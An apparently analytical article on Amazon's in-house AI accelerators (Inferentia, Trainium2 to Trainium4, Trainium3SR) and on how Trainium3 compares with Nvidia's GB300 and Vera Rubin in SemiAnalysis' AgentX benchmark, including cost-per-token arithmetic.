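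Daniel Newman, an analyst at Futurum, takes the warrant as proof that Amazon is serious about Qualcomm. "Amazon does not take equity in a vendor it plans to test-drive," he told Fierce Network. The terms offer only limited support for this view, because Amazon can exercise the warrant without paying cash and then sell the shares. It could therefore hold the warrant and still treat Qualcomm as a trial. Amazon's initial purchase commitments are better evidence, because it has to spend money to honor them.

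Newman also pointed out that $60 billion is four times Qualcomm's annual data center target for fiscal 2029. His comparison sets ten years of possible purchases against one year of sales. Averaged over ten years, $60 billion is $6 billion a year, or 40% of the $15 billion target. Amazon would still be a very large customer at that level, but a warrant can make demand look stronger than it is, even without circular payments, when people treat the threshold for earning all the shares as a sales forecast.

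## What AI chips does Amazon design itself?

Amazon will use any chips it buys from Qualcomm alongside accelerators it designs itself. The main one is Trainium3, which AWS customers have been able to rent since December 2025. On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced a second chip that works with Trainium3 to speed up decode. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. Annapurna Labs, an Amazon subsidiary, designs all of these chips, as well as Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, a series of cards that take networking and security work off a server's main processor.

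### From Inferentia to Trainium3

Amazon bought Annapurna, then a young Israeli company, in early 2015 for a reported $350 million. Annapurna's first AI chip, Inferentia, reached customers in December 2019. It ran only inference, and models were small at the time. Each chip had 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which it read at about 50 gigabytes per second. By the bandwidth rule, a language model with 7 billion one-byte parameters could produce at most seven tokens per second on it.

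Trainium1 arrived in October 2022 and Inferentia2 in April 2023. Both had 32 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 820 gigabytes per second, which raises the limit for the same model to 117 tokens per second. They also had the same compute cores. The main difference was that Trainium1 had more links to other chips, because training spreads one model over many chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote in December 2024 that both were uncompetitive for the largest models because of weak specifications and poorly integrated software.

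Amazon tried to fix this with Trainium2, which it announced in November 2023 (Amazon, 2023) and released to customers in December 2024. The chip has eight cores and 96 gibibytes of memory, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and about three and a half times Trainium1's bandwidth. Amazon also began to sell a larger machine called the UltraServer, which uses a fast connection called NeuronLink to join four servers of 16 chips each, for a total of 64 chips (Amazon, *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available*, 2024). Trainium3 followed in December 2025.

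### One line for training and inference

Amazon does not appear to have announced an Inferentia3, and Trainium now handles both training and inference. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026), a roundup of announcements from its yearly cloud conference, includes a Trainium4 preview but no new Inferentia. A year earlier, AWS noted that customers were using Trainium heavily for inference, although it had launched the line for training, as Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* reports. AWS now advertises Trainium3 on "cost per token", a measure of inference, as well as on training time.

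Despite its name, Trainium has historically been better at inference than at training for research, according to Chen and Patel (2026) in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*. They argue that the designs of models already in service change slowly, so engineers have time to fit them to the chip, while researchers keep trying new designs and need software that can handle all of them, which Amazon's could not.

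Using a single chip line for training and inference also makes practical sense. Large language models need HBM and fast links for both, so a chip that is good for one has most of what the other requires. Reinforcement learning uses both, because the model makes many attempts at a task (inference) and the system then adjusts the weights according to how the attempts scored (training). 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese account of an AWS technical talk, notes that Trainium customers can move capacity between training and inference as their needs change. With a separate chip for each, one group of chips would often sit idle while the other was overloaded.

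### The 2025 reorganization

In December 2025, Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS's reporting line. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes a separate organization under Peter DeSantis, a longtime AWS executive. DeSantis reports to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, rather than to Matt Garman, who runs AWS. Annapurna also has its own profit and loss account, which suits Amazon's plan to sell Trainium chips outside its cloud from 2027.

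Amazon put its AI model researchers under DeSantis too, so they now have the same boss as its chip designers. In December 2026, the two groups presented a model and a decode chip that they had designed together.

The change also makes Annapurna formally more independent of AWS, its largest customer, so AWS can compare Annapurna's chips with those from Nvidia or Qualcomm much as a buyer would. But Jassy oversees both, and he is unlikely to let AWS drop Trainium over a small difference in price.

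### Inside a Trainium3 chip

A Trainium3 chip has eight cores, which Amazon calls NeuronCores. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* lists four kinds of compute engine in each core. The tensor engine multiplies grids of numbers and does most of the computation. The vector engine computes sums over rows of numbers, and the scalar engine applies a function to one number at a time. A programmable block called GPSIMD handles irregular operations that don't suit the other three.

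The tensor engine works on tiles, which are small rectangular blocks cut from a model's much larger grids. A multiplication goes through four steps:

1. A data-movement engine copies a tile of weights from HBM into the core's working memory, 32 megabytes of SRAM known as SBUF.
2. The tensor engine loads the tile into its array of multipliers and passes the numbers for each token through it.
3. The results add up in a smaller memory, PSUM, until the engine has gone through every tile that contributes to them.
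4. The vector and scalar engines do the remaining arithmetic and write the output back to SBUF for the next multiplication.

All the engines can run at once, so the data-movement engines fetch the next tiles while the tensor engine processes the current ones.

A tile of 128 rows and 128 columns occupies about 16 kilobytes at one byte per weight. A core with an eighth of the chip's memory bandwidth takes about 27 nanoseconds to fetch the tile, while the tensor engine, at full speed, takes 0.1 nanoseconds to multiply it by one token's numbers. Arithmetic and fetching take equally long at about 260 tokens, and decode reaches that number only with hundreds of users at once.

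### How it differs from a GPU

Annapurna designed Trainium around tiles from the beginning, whereas Nvidia's processors began as graphics chips. Nvidia's processors run thousands of small programs called threads, each of which originally worked out the color of a pixel. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) traces how Nvidia has added hardware for AI since 2017, starting with units that multiply tiles, then an engine that moves tiles between HBM and SRAM, and most recently a memory for accumulating results.

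The two companies' chips therefore now have many of the same parts but control them differently. On a GPU, the hardware switches to another group of threads when one has to wait for data, and a cache automatically keeps recently used data close by. On Trainium3, whose SRAM is not a cache, the compiler (the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip) decides in advance what goes into SBUF, when it arrives and when something else replaces it. This lets Annapurna use less silicon for scheduling and makes the timing easier to predict. However, a poor plan from the compiler leaves the engines idle, and the hardware does little to make up for it.

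Measurements by Chen and colleagues support at least part of the case for this design. They found that Trainium3 could use its full HBM bandwidth even when moving data in small pieces, while Nvidia's GPUs could not. This should help with decode, because inference software commonly stores KV caches in many small blocks. Annapurna's engineers taught Chen and colleagues the architecture and checked their experiments, so the paper's explanation of why the design works is close to Amazon's own. The measurements are easier to trust than that explanation because the benchmark code is public.

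Relying on the compiler made Trainium hard to program. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* explains that, at launch, programmers had to address the chip's eight cores individually or in pairs. Specialists at Amazon and the AI company Anthropic wanted this because it let them control every detail. Most researchers would rather treat the chip as one large core, which AWS didn't plan to offer until mid-2026.

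Opinions differ on how much of a problem the software still is. Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it was no longer the huge challenge it had been. A month earlier, after using Trainium3 for some weeks, Chen and Patel liked the direction of the software but had run into bugs, and they called it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different workloads they tested. Chen and colleagues ran inference, where a few well-known models account for much of the demand and Amazon can tune each of them, while Chen and Patel tested training, where users need a far wider range of functions.

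### The 144-chip UltraServer

Amazon's Trainium3 uses a 3-nanometer process, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. Each chip has 144 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes per second, and performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second (2.5 petaflops) on 8-bit numbers (FP8). By Tom's Hardware's figures, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, also from 2025, has twice the memory and 1.6 times the bandwidth. Trainium3 is the smaller chip by these measures, and Amazon depends on connecting many of them.

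The largest UltraServer has 144 chips in two racks, with a total of 20.7 terabytes of HBM and 706 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. In the Trainium2 version, each chip had direct links only to certain neighbors, so a message to a distant chip had to pass through others. For Trainium3, Amazon put switches between the chips. Electronic Specifier's *Key features of AWS’ new AI chip, Trainium3* puts the resulting chip-to-chip delay at under 10 microseconds. NeuronLink's bandwidth also doubled, to 2.56 terabytes per second per chip. Mixture-of-experts models gain most from the switches, because the experts for the next token may be on any chip in the machine.

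Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) reports that a Trainium3 UltraServer delivers 362 petaflops, up to 4.4 times the compute of a Trainium2 UltraServer. More than half of that gain comes from adding chips. The new machine has 2.25 times as many, and each is about 1.9 times as fast. The added chips also account for more than half of the "almost 4x" increase in memory bandwidth, since each chip has only 1.7 times as much.

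The extra chips can't explain Amazon's claim of four times the energy efficiency, because they use more power too. If the claim meant peak operations per watt, a Trainium3 chip would have to do almost twice the work of a Trainium2 chip on about half the power. Only six months before the launch, AWS expected a 50% efficiency gain, according to SiliconANGLE. Amazon was more likely counting finished work, such as tokens. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) reports that Trainium3 produces more than five times as many output tokens per megawatt as Trainium2 at a similar speed for each user.

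Better software and larger batches can raise that number as much as the chip itself does. Customers running GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, got about three times the throughput per chip, according to Electronic Specifier, although neither arithmetic speed nor memory bandwidth had doubled. Other improvements must account for the rest of the gain. Trainium3's larger memory has room for more users' KV caches, and its switches reduce the time chips wait for one another.

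### Trainium3SR

Trainium3SR pairs Trainium3 with a new SRAM chip, although some reports use the name for the new chip alone. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) stresses that Trainium3SR is not a new version of Trainium3. Amazon designed the SRAM chip in-house, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026). The chip is only for inference, like Inferentia2 three and a half years earlier, but it carries the Trainium name.

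A request passes through several Amazon chips in turn. According to 智东西, Trainium3 processes the prompt and sends the work over Amazon's data center network to the SRAM chips, which generate the answer. If the model uses a tool, for example to run code, a Graviton5 processor handles that step. Trainium4 will be able to replace Trainium3 in the system.

The handover takes at least 80 milliseconds for a KV cache of 16 gigabytes, which a long conversation with a large model can have, even at 1.6 terabits per second, the top speed of Amazon's newest Nitro card. The system can reduce the delay by sending each layer's cache as soon as it is ready. Even the full 80 milliseconds hardly matters before an answer of several thousand tokens, but it is longer than the 45 milliseconds it takes to generate a 100-token answer at 2,200 tokens per second.

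Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, a language model for programming and AI agents that it released the same day. Even on Trainium3 alone, Ergo's 400 tokens per second is more than twice the speed of most models of similar capability, according to Dotson. Amazon offers the faster paired system, which it calls "Turbo mode", only as a limited preview and has not set a price. At Ergo's normal price, which TrustList's *Ergo* lists as $3 per million output tokens, a user who received 2,200 tokens per second continuously would pay about $24 an hour. Unless many users can share the system at close to full speed, Amazon will have to charge more.

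### The bandwidth rule applied to Ergo

Ergo is a mixture of experts with 1.1 trillion parameters, and Xie and colleagues report that 55 billion of them are active for any one token. At one byte each, the chips must read 55 gigabytes per token. For a single user with a short conversation, that requires:

400 tokens per second × 55 gigabytes = 22 terabytes per second

2,200 tokens per second × 55 gigabytes = 121 terabytes per second

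Four and a half Trainium3 chips have a combined bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, and 25 chips have 121. The chips must also have enough memory to hold all of the model's experts, because any of them may be needed next. The 8-bit version of Ergo is 1.17 terabytes, so it needs at least nine Trainium3 chips.

A full UltraServer's 706 terabytes per second is almost six times the bandwidth that the faster speed requires, so a bandwidth shortage can't be why Amazon needed another chip. A likelier reason is the delay when chips exchange results. At 2,200 tokens per second, the system has 0.45 milliseconds to produce each token. Suppose Ergo has 60 layers and the chips exchange results three times per layer. Each token would then require 180 exchanges, and each exchange could take at most 2.5 microseconds, even if reading and arithmetic took no time. The limit of "under 10 microseconds" for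 Trainium3's switches doesn't guarantee exchanges that fast.

SRAM almost eliminates a different delay, the wait before memory starts delivering data. With HBM, this wait becomes a large part of the read time when a layer is spread over many chips, because each chip has only a thin slice of the layer to read. LeMagIT's headline describes the new chip's memory as 58 times faster. If the comparison is with Trainium3's HBM, that would be about 284 terabytes per second, more than twice what Ergo needs at its peak speed.

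The drawback of SRAM is its limited capacity. Storing Ergo's 8-bit weights would take more than 5,000 chips with 230 megabytes each, the capacity of Groq's SRAM chip. Amazon's chip presumably holds much more, but its system still has to divide the model among many chips, which also have to exchange results.

#### Lower precision and several tokens at once

Amazon has not tied its speed figures to one byte per parameter, and the model's makers have several ways to reduce the reading.

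| How the system runs Ergo | Read per token | Bandwidth for 400 tokens per second | Bandwidth for 2,200 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, one token at a time | 55 GB | 22 TB/s | 121 TB/s |
| 4-bit weights, one token at a time | 27.5 GB | 11 TB/s | 60.5 TB/s |
| 8-bit weights, three tokens per pass, same experts | 18 GB | 7 TB/s | 40 TB/s |
| 8-bit weights, three tokens per pass, unrelated experts | 50 GB | 20 TB/s | 110 TB/s |

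Lowering precision is the most dependable way to reduce bandwidth. Using 4-bit weights cuts all the bandwidth figures by slightly less than half. Ergo's 4-bit file is 626 gigabytes, rather than the 550 that exactly 4 bits per weight would give, because such formats also store scaling factors and often keep some weights at higher precision.

The last two rows of the table assume speculative decoding, with Ergo checking four guessed tokens in one pass and accepting three on average. In an ordinary model, all four tokens would use the same weights, but for each token Ergo uses its own selection of 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, plus one shared expert. The 248 unselected experts hold 1,045 billion parameters, or about 4.2 billion per expert across all layers. The eight selected experts therefore hold about 34 billion of the 55 billion active parameters, and only the other 21 billion are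 used for every token.

If the four tokens use the same experts, the system reads 55 gigabytes once and produces three accepted tokens. If the experts used by each token are unrelated, the four tokens need about 30 experts per layer in total. The system reads 150 gigabytes in that pass, or 50 per accepted token, which is hardly less than before. Text usually falls between these cases. These figures exclude the data read by the small model that makes the guesses.

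Speculative decoding helps more with the delays between chips. At three tokens per pass, Ergo needs 733 passes per second to reach 2,200 tokens per second, so each pass can take 1.4 milliseconds. Each of the 180 exchanges in the example could then last up to 7.6 microseconds, three times as long as without speculative decoding. Amazon may well be using both methods. If so, it needs well below 121 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

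#### Many users and long conversations

Serving many users raises the bandwidth requirement again. If 64 users' tokens choose their experts independently, together they need about 222 of the 256 experts in each layer. Each pass then reads about 957 gigabytes, almost the entire model, and 400 passes per second require 383 terabytes per second. That is more than half the bandwidth of an UltraServer, before counting any KV caches. Its 144 chips are therefore a reasonable number for 64 users, even though they look excessive for one.

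Ergo's design limits those caches. Attention layers use information from earlier tokens, but three out of every four in Ergo use only the most recent ones, so their caches stop growing once the conversation reaches a certain length. For very long conversations, the total cache is close to a quarter of the size it would otherwise be, which is especially useful on chips with little memory. Xie and colleagues call the architecture otherwise very conservative, but they single out one function in Ergo's experts that turns many intermediate values into zeros. Software can skip some work for zeros, which may reduce the reading a little further.

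### Trainium4

Garman set out the targets for Trainium4 in December 2026. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes him as promising ten times Trainium3's compute with 4-bit numbers (FP4), five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. 智东西 adds that NeuronLink's bandwidth will double and that up to 1,152 chips will work as one machine. Amazon is also designing the chip to work with Nvidia's NVLink connections. The Trainium4 figures in this table come from applying these targets to Trainium3's figures.

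| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | December 2024 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| Peak arithmetic | 1.3 petaflops (FP8) | 2.5 petaflops (FP8 or FP4) | 25 petaflops (FP4) |
| HBM capacity | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 24.5 TB/s |
| NeuronLink bandwidth | 1.28 TB/s | 2.56 TB/s | 5.1 TB/s |
| Chips in the largest UltraServer | 64 | 144 | 1,152 |

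The tenfold increase partly reflects the choice of number format. Trainium3 processes 4-bit numbers (FP4) no faster than 8-bit ones (FP8). In December 2025, NAND Research reported that Amazon was targeting six times the FP4 compute and three times the FP8 compute for Trainium4, which would make the new chip twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. If that ratio still holds, the new target means five times the compute for customers who stay with 8-bit numbers.

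The target for memory bandwidth also rose, from four times Trainium3's to five. Constellation Research had already reported in 2025 that memory capacity would double. The new targets give Trainium4 the same ratio of compute to memory bandwidth as Trainium3. Both chips need about 260 tokens per pass to keep their tensor engines fully busy, whereas Trainium4 would have needed about 190 under the 2025 targets. Trainium4 will therefore be much faster than Trainium3 but no better suited to small batches.

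AI agents account for some of the rise in compute. According to 智东西, AWS had a group of agents run hundreds of experiments in parallel to cut the power use of the chip's circuits. Formal methods, which prove mathematically whether a circuit is correct, eliminated designs that would have given wrong results. Chip design software then estimated the speed and power use of the rest, and each round built on the ones before. The agents did months of work in less than a week and made one important training circuit 30% more energy-efficient. AWS calls this one of the main reasons for the higher target. It can't be the only one, since the target rose 67%, from six times to ten.

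The bandwidth target of 24.5 terabytes per second depends more on suppliers. Amazon buys its HBM, so it can reach the target only if memory makers deliver enough sufficiently fast parts. At Ma and Patterson's figure of about 2 terabytes per second for an HBM4 stack, each chip would need about twelve stacks. With eight stacks, each stack would have to be about 50% faster.

Garman also promised that Trainium4 would be "twice as power-efficient". If he meant FP4 operations per watt, a chip with ten times the compute would draw five times the power, which seems too much even for liquid cooling. He may have meant 8-bit operations or the output of a complete system.

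#### A new way to compress numbers

Trainium4 will have hardware for Computed Permutation Trellis Coding, a compression method that AWS invented. Four bits can represent 16 different values. The simplest scheme spaces these values evenly, although most weights in a trained model lie near the middle of the range. AWS calculates that even spacing makes effective use of 78% of the four bits, and that placing more of the values near the middle raises this to 84%. The new method encodes up to 256 numbers together rather than one at a time and reaches 98%.

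The weights stay compressed until they arrive on the chip, where dedicated circuits unpack them with almost no extra work for the compute engines. A customer can run more accurate 4-bit models, or 3-bit models at about today's 4-bit quality. At 3 bits, Ergo would read about 21 gigabytes per token instead of 27.5. AWS also used the method to shrink KV caches by a factor of 3.54 with almost no loss of quality. These results come from AWS's own tests, and customers can't check them until they have the chip.

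If Trainium4 meets its targets, five chips will have enough memory for Ergo's 8-bit weights and just enough theoretical bandwidth for 2,200 tokens per second. No system reaches its full theoretical bandwidth, but using so few chips would also reduce the delays between them. The case for a separate SRAM chip would then be weaker, at least at today's speeds.

Trainium2 and Trainium3 each came out about a year after Amazon first announced them, but Trainium4 will take at least nineteen months. Garman expects Trainium4 UltraServers only to "start landing in production" in the second half of 2027, so Amazon probably won't have large numbers of them before 2028.

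## How do Amazon's chips compare with Nvidia's in tests?

The fullest public comparison dates from November 2026, when Amazon submitted Trainium3 to AgentX, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis. Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra processors. Their performance per chip was almost equal. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, was ahead of both.

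### How AgentX works

A coding agent works in many short steps. The model reads the conversation so far, writes a command or a few lines of code, waits for a tool to run it, and starts again with the result added to the prompt. AgentX, part of the InferenceX benchmark (formerly InferenceMAX), replays 393 such sessions against a server. The sessions came from SemiAnalysis' own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*).

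According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, the median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In 175 of the sessions, the agent starts temporary sub-agents, often several at a time, that each work on part of the task. The recordings preserve the length and timing of each request and show which blocks of a prompt repeat earlier ones. They contain no prompts or code, so the test software fills the blocks with invented text. Each simulated agent waits for the replies it needs before it sends its next request. SemiAnalysis measures for one hour after a warm-up and repeats the test with different numbers of agents.

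The repetition matters because a server can reuse its KV cache for text it has already processed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that up to 99.2% of a typical prompt can be reused. A server that still has the cache therefore needs to prefill only about 1,100 of the 142,000 tokens. If the cache no longer fits, the server must fetch it from slower memory or compute it again. AgentX therefore tests memory and scheduling as well as arithmetic.

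SemiAnalysis reports three main measures:

- Throughput is the number of tokens per second that each chip produces for all users together.
- Speed per user is how fast one agent receives its tokens. SemiAnalysis calculates it from the 90th percentile of the delay between tokens, so it reflects slow moments rather than the average.
- Time to first token is the wait before an answer begins.

Operators can give each user faster output by accepting lower total throughput. In one configuration of Nvidia chips, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A fair comparison therefore measures both systems' throughput at the same speed per user.

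### Trainium3 and the GB300

SemiAnalysis tested the chips with GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model with 4-bit numbers on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) gives Trainium3's lead in work per dollar at four speeds. It also gives SemiAnalysis' estimates that an hour of use costs a large cloud company $1.05 for a Trainium3 chip and $2.31 for a GB300 processor. Multiplying the lead per dollar by 1.05 ÷ 2.31 gives Trainium3's work per chip relative to the GB300's.

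| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Trainium3's work per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Trainium3's work per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The 4% lead in the headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) and Faisal's "2.28x" describe the same result, but the 4% is measured per chip and the 2.28x per dollar.

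Chen and colleagues, who published the results for SemiAnalysis, rank Trainium3 above every accelerator except Vera Rubin at every speed on the cost curve. The lower-ranked chips include Nvidia's B300, which puts Blackwell Ultra processors in ordinary servers, and AMD's MI355X. SemiAnalysis estimates that an MI355X costs $1.50 an hour, so Trainium3 is the cheapest of these chips as well as the most productive per dollar.

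Responses took longer to start on Trainium3 than on the GB300. EconoTimes reports that, at peak performance, the 90th-percentile time to first token was 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and 1.8 seconds on the GB300. Quilici and colleagues expect this time to stay between 0.2 and 5 seconds in most production systems for agents, so Trainium3 is just within that range.

The wait for the first token is a large part of the total response time when answers are short. At 250 tokens per second, a 444-token answer takes 1.8 seconds to produce. A request that waited 4.5 seconds would finish after 6.3 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for one that waited 1.8. Most requests wait less than that, and Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 very competitive on total time, although they saw room for improvement in the time to the first token. Amazon could shorten the wait by serving fewer users on each chip, but would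 lose some of its lead per dollar.

### Cost and margin

The hourly figures cover the chip's purchase price, spread over its life, and the cost of running it. The GB300's purchase price includes Nvidia's profit. For Trainium3, Amazon pays the companies that make the chip and its parts, including their profit, but no merchant chipmaker adds a margin on top. Xie and colleagues see the "huge markups" of Amazon's competitors as its opening, and cite "your margin is my opportunity," a saying of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

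A slower chip can cost less per token. In a hypothetical case, a company can buy a chip for $40,000 that produces 1,000 tokens per second, or make its own for $10,000 that produces 700. Both last 40,000 hours.

| | Bought chip | Own chip | Bought chip at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $40,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Purchase price per hour | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Power and space per hour | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
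| Total per hour | $1.50 | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Tokens per hour | 3.6 million | 2.52 million | 3.6 million |
| Tokens per dollar | 2.4 million | 3.36 million | 3.6 million |

The company's own chip is 30% slower than the one it buys but produces 40% more tokens per dollar. Halving the price of the bought chip would be enough to make it produce more tokens per dollar than the company's own.

The example leaves out the cost of designing the chip. A $1 billion design would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip, or 2.5 cents an hour, if the company made a million of them. If it made only 50,000, the design would add $20,000 to each and raise the total cost to $1.25 an hour. The company would then get about 2 million tokens per dollar, fewer than from the bought chip at full price. Only a very large user can profit from designing its own chip to avoid a supplier's margin.

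A chip can also be too slow to compete at any price. Even if the company's own chip were free, power and space would still cost $0.50 an hour, so it would need to produce at least a third as many tokens as the full-price chip to match its cost per token. Quilici and colleagues found a real example in August 2026 with GLM 5.3. At 150 tokens per second per user, AMD's chips were so much slower than Nvidia's on the same open-source software that they would have cost more per token even if they had been free.

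The costs in the AgentX comparison are estimates. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* bases the GB300 figure on price surveys from July 2026 and a model of cloud costs. Trainium3's cost is probably less certain, because Amazon doesn't sell the chip yet. If it were $1.50 an hour instead of $1.05, Trainium3 would still deliver 1.4 to 1.6 times the GB300's performance per dollar. The GB300 wouldn't catch up at any of the four speeds unless Trainium3 cost about $2.08 an hour, nearly double the estimate. An error that large seems unlikely, so Trainium3 probably leads per dollar even if the cost model is somewhat wrong.

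Nvidia could remove the lead by cutting the GB300's purchase price by more than half. The GB300's hourly cost would have to fall to about $1.17 to match Trainium3 at 140 tokens per second, and to $1.01 at 250, and the purchase price is the only part of that cost Nvidia controls.

### Would a cloud customer see the saving?

The $1.05 is Amazon's cost. Customers who rent Trainium3 pay the price AWS sets, and AWS can keep part of the saving as profit. To attract customers from Nvidia, it only has to offer a discount large enough to make switching worthwhile.

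If AWS rented out a Trainium3 chip for 30% less than a GB300, and both chips performed as they did in the AgentX results, the customer would get 1.3 to 1.5 times as much work per dollar. AWS would keep the rest of the advantage. A customer spending $1 million a year on GB300 chips would save between $220,000 and $330,000, which might be just enough to pay the engineers needed to move and maintain the software. A customer spending $100 million would save more than $20 million and need much the same engineering work.

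Many customers never choose a chip, because they buy a model's output by the token through a service such as Bedrock. For them, a cheaper chip matters only if AWS lowers the price of tokens or offers faster answers at the same price. Companies that buy Trainium3 outright when Amazon starts selling it in 2027 will also benefit less from the chip's lower cost than Amazon does, since Amazon will presumably add its own margin.

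### How much of the lead is software?

The chips' specifications explain only part of Trainium3's two-to-one lead. A GB300 processor costs 2.2 times as much per hour as a Trainium3 chip. It has twice the memory, 1.6 times the memory bandwidth and, by Tom's Hardware's figures, nearly twice the 8-bit arithmetic. Per dollar, Trainium3 therefore has about a tenth more memory and arithmetic and a little over a third more bandwidth. Nvidia's chip, unlike Trainium3, should gain further from 4-bit numbers. The rest of Trainium3's lead must come from how fully each system used its hardware.

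Chen and colleagues credit the chip's design for part of this, especially its ability to use all its memory bandwidth when reading small pieces of data. Faisal adds that SemiAnalysis also credited wide expert parallelism. GLM is a mixture-of-experts model, and Amazon spreads its experts over many chips, so each chip holds only a few and can read an expert's weights once for many users' tokens. Both explanations are plausible, but poorly tuned Nvidia software would produce the same results.

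Better software can make Nvidia's older chips much faster. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company used its AI system, Maxwell, to tune the serving of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another open model, on Nvidia's B200. The tuned system reached three times vLLM's peak throughput on AgentX and twice its speed per user with more than a hundred sessions running. It also beat the comparable published results for the GB300, a newer chip. doubleAI is reporting on its own product, and the model is different from the one in the Trainium3 comparison, but the threefold gain is larger than Trainium3's lead.

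In a separate test with fixed prompts, SemiAnalysis verified that a program called TileRT reached 340 tokens per second for a single user of GLM on eight B200s. The previous best on any hardware was 181, on the GB300. The bandwidth rule gives a theoretical limit of about 3,000 for eight B200s with 4-bit weights. TileRT serves only one request at a time, so it is poorly suited to lowering the cost per token, but its speed shows how far ordinary software was from the limit.

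Software updates can change the rankings without any new hardware. In August 2026, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar on one DeepSeek model until improvements to the vLLM software put Nvidia ahead, a few days before Quilici and colleagues published their results.

The case most like Amazon's is Google's. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that Google's own AI chip, the TPU, beat Nvidia's GB300 on the Qwen3.5 model. Nvidia then put engineers and groups of AI agents to work on the problem late into the night and at weekends, but its first new GB300 entry was still 1.64 times worse per dollar across most of the curve. Shan and colleagues thought Nvidia could regain a slight lead with 4-bit numbers, but that on some models it could not if both chips used 8-bit numbers. This suggests that Nvidia can narrow Trainium3's lead, but that a cheaper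 rival chip can keep some advantage even after Nvidia responds.

### Who ran the test, and on what

Amazon supplied the Trainium3 entry on November 25, and SemiAnalysis labels the results an "official preview" that may change as it checks them. Amazon's engineers also checked Chen and colleagues' chip measurements, so the company had ample opportunity to show Trainium3 at its best. Nvidia and AMD have the same opportunity with their own chips, and their engineers worked with SemiAnalysis on AgentX before its launch. The bigger difference may be time, since Nvidia had been tuning for AgentX for months, though it could still be unprepared for a particular model.

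Amazon's result covers only the GLM model, and it is a weak guide to performance on other models because chip rankings differ greatly between them. Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia far ahead of AMD on MiniMax M3. On Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, AMD's MI355X delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 over part of the range. Nvidia's 72-processor racks performed worse on M3 than its cheaper eight-processor servers, partly because the software that directs requests within a rack became a bottleneck.

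The workload is also narrow, since all 393 sessions come from one research firm's programming work and have much longer prompts than an ordinary chatbot receives. The replay does not check whether the model writes good code. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* recommends testing quality separately, which matters here because 4-bit numbers can make a model less accurate. Shan and colleagues make that point about Nvidia's 4-bit results in the comparison with Google. Amazon and Nvidia both ran GLM at 4 bits, which makes their comparison fairer.

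Quilici and colleagues note that AI companies consider work per megawatt as well as cost, because electricity is hard to obtain. A company with money to spare but a fixed power supply might choose a more expensive chip if it produced more tokens from the same electricity.

### Vera Rubin

Faisal reports that, according to Nvidia's own figures on the AgentX dashboard, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. This gap is larger than the one between Trainium3 and the GB300, and it includes Nvidia's margin. To achieve this at the same hourly cost as a GB300 processor, a Vera Rubin processor would have to do more than seven times the work of a Trainium3 chip. It probably costs more, which would make the gap per chip even wider.

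Nvidia claims even larger gains over its own previous generation. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports Nvidia's August figures from AgentX, in which Vera Rubin has up to 30 times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt and a cost per token up to 35 times lower. Combining the 3.3 with Trainium3's lead over the GB300 gives only about a sevenfold improvement per dollar. The larger numbers probably come from speeds at which Blackwell can serve very few users. NVIDIA (2026) also reported in November that Vera Rubin led the agent results in MLPerf Endpoints, a separate industry benchmark.

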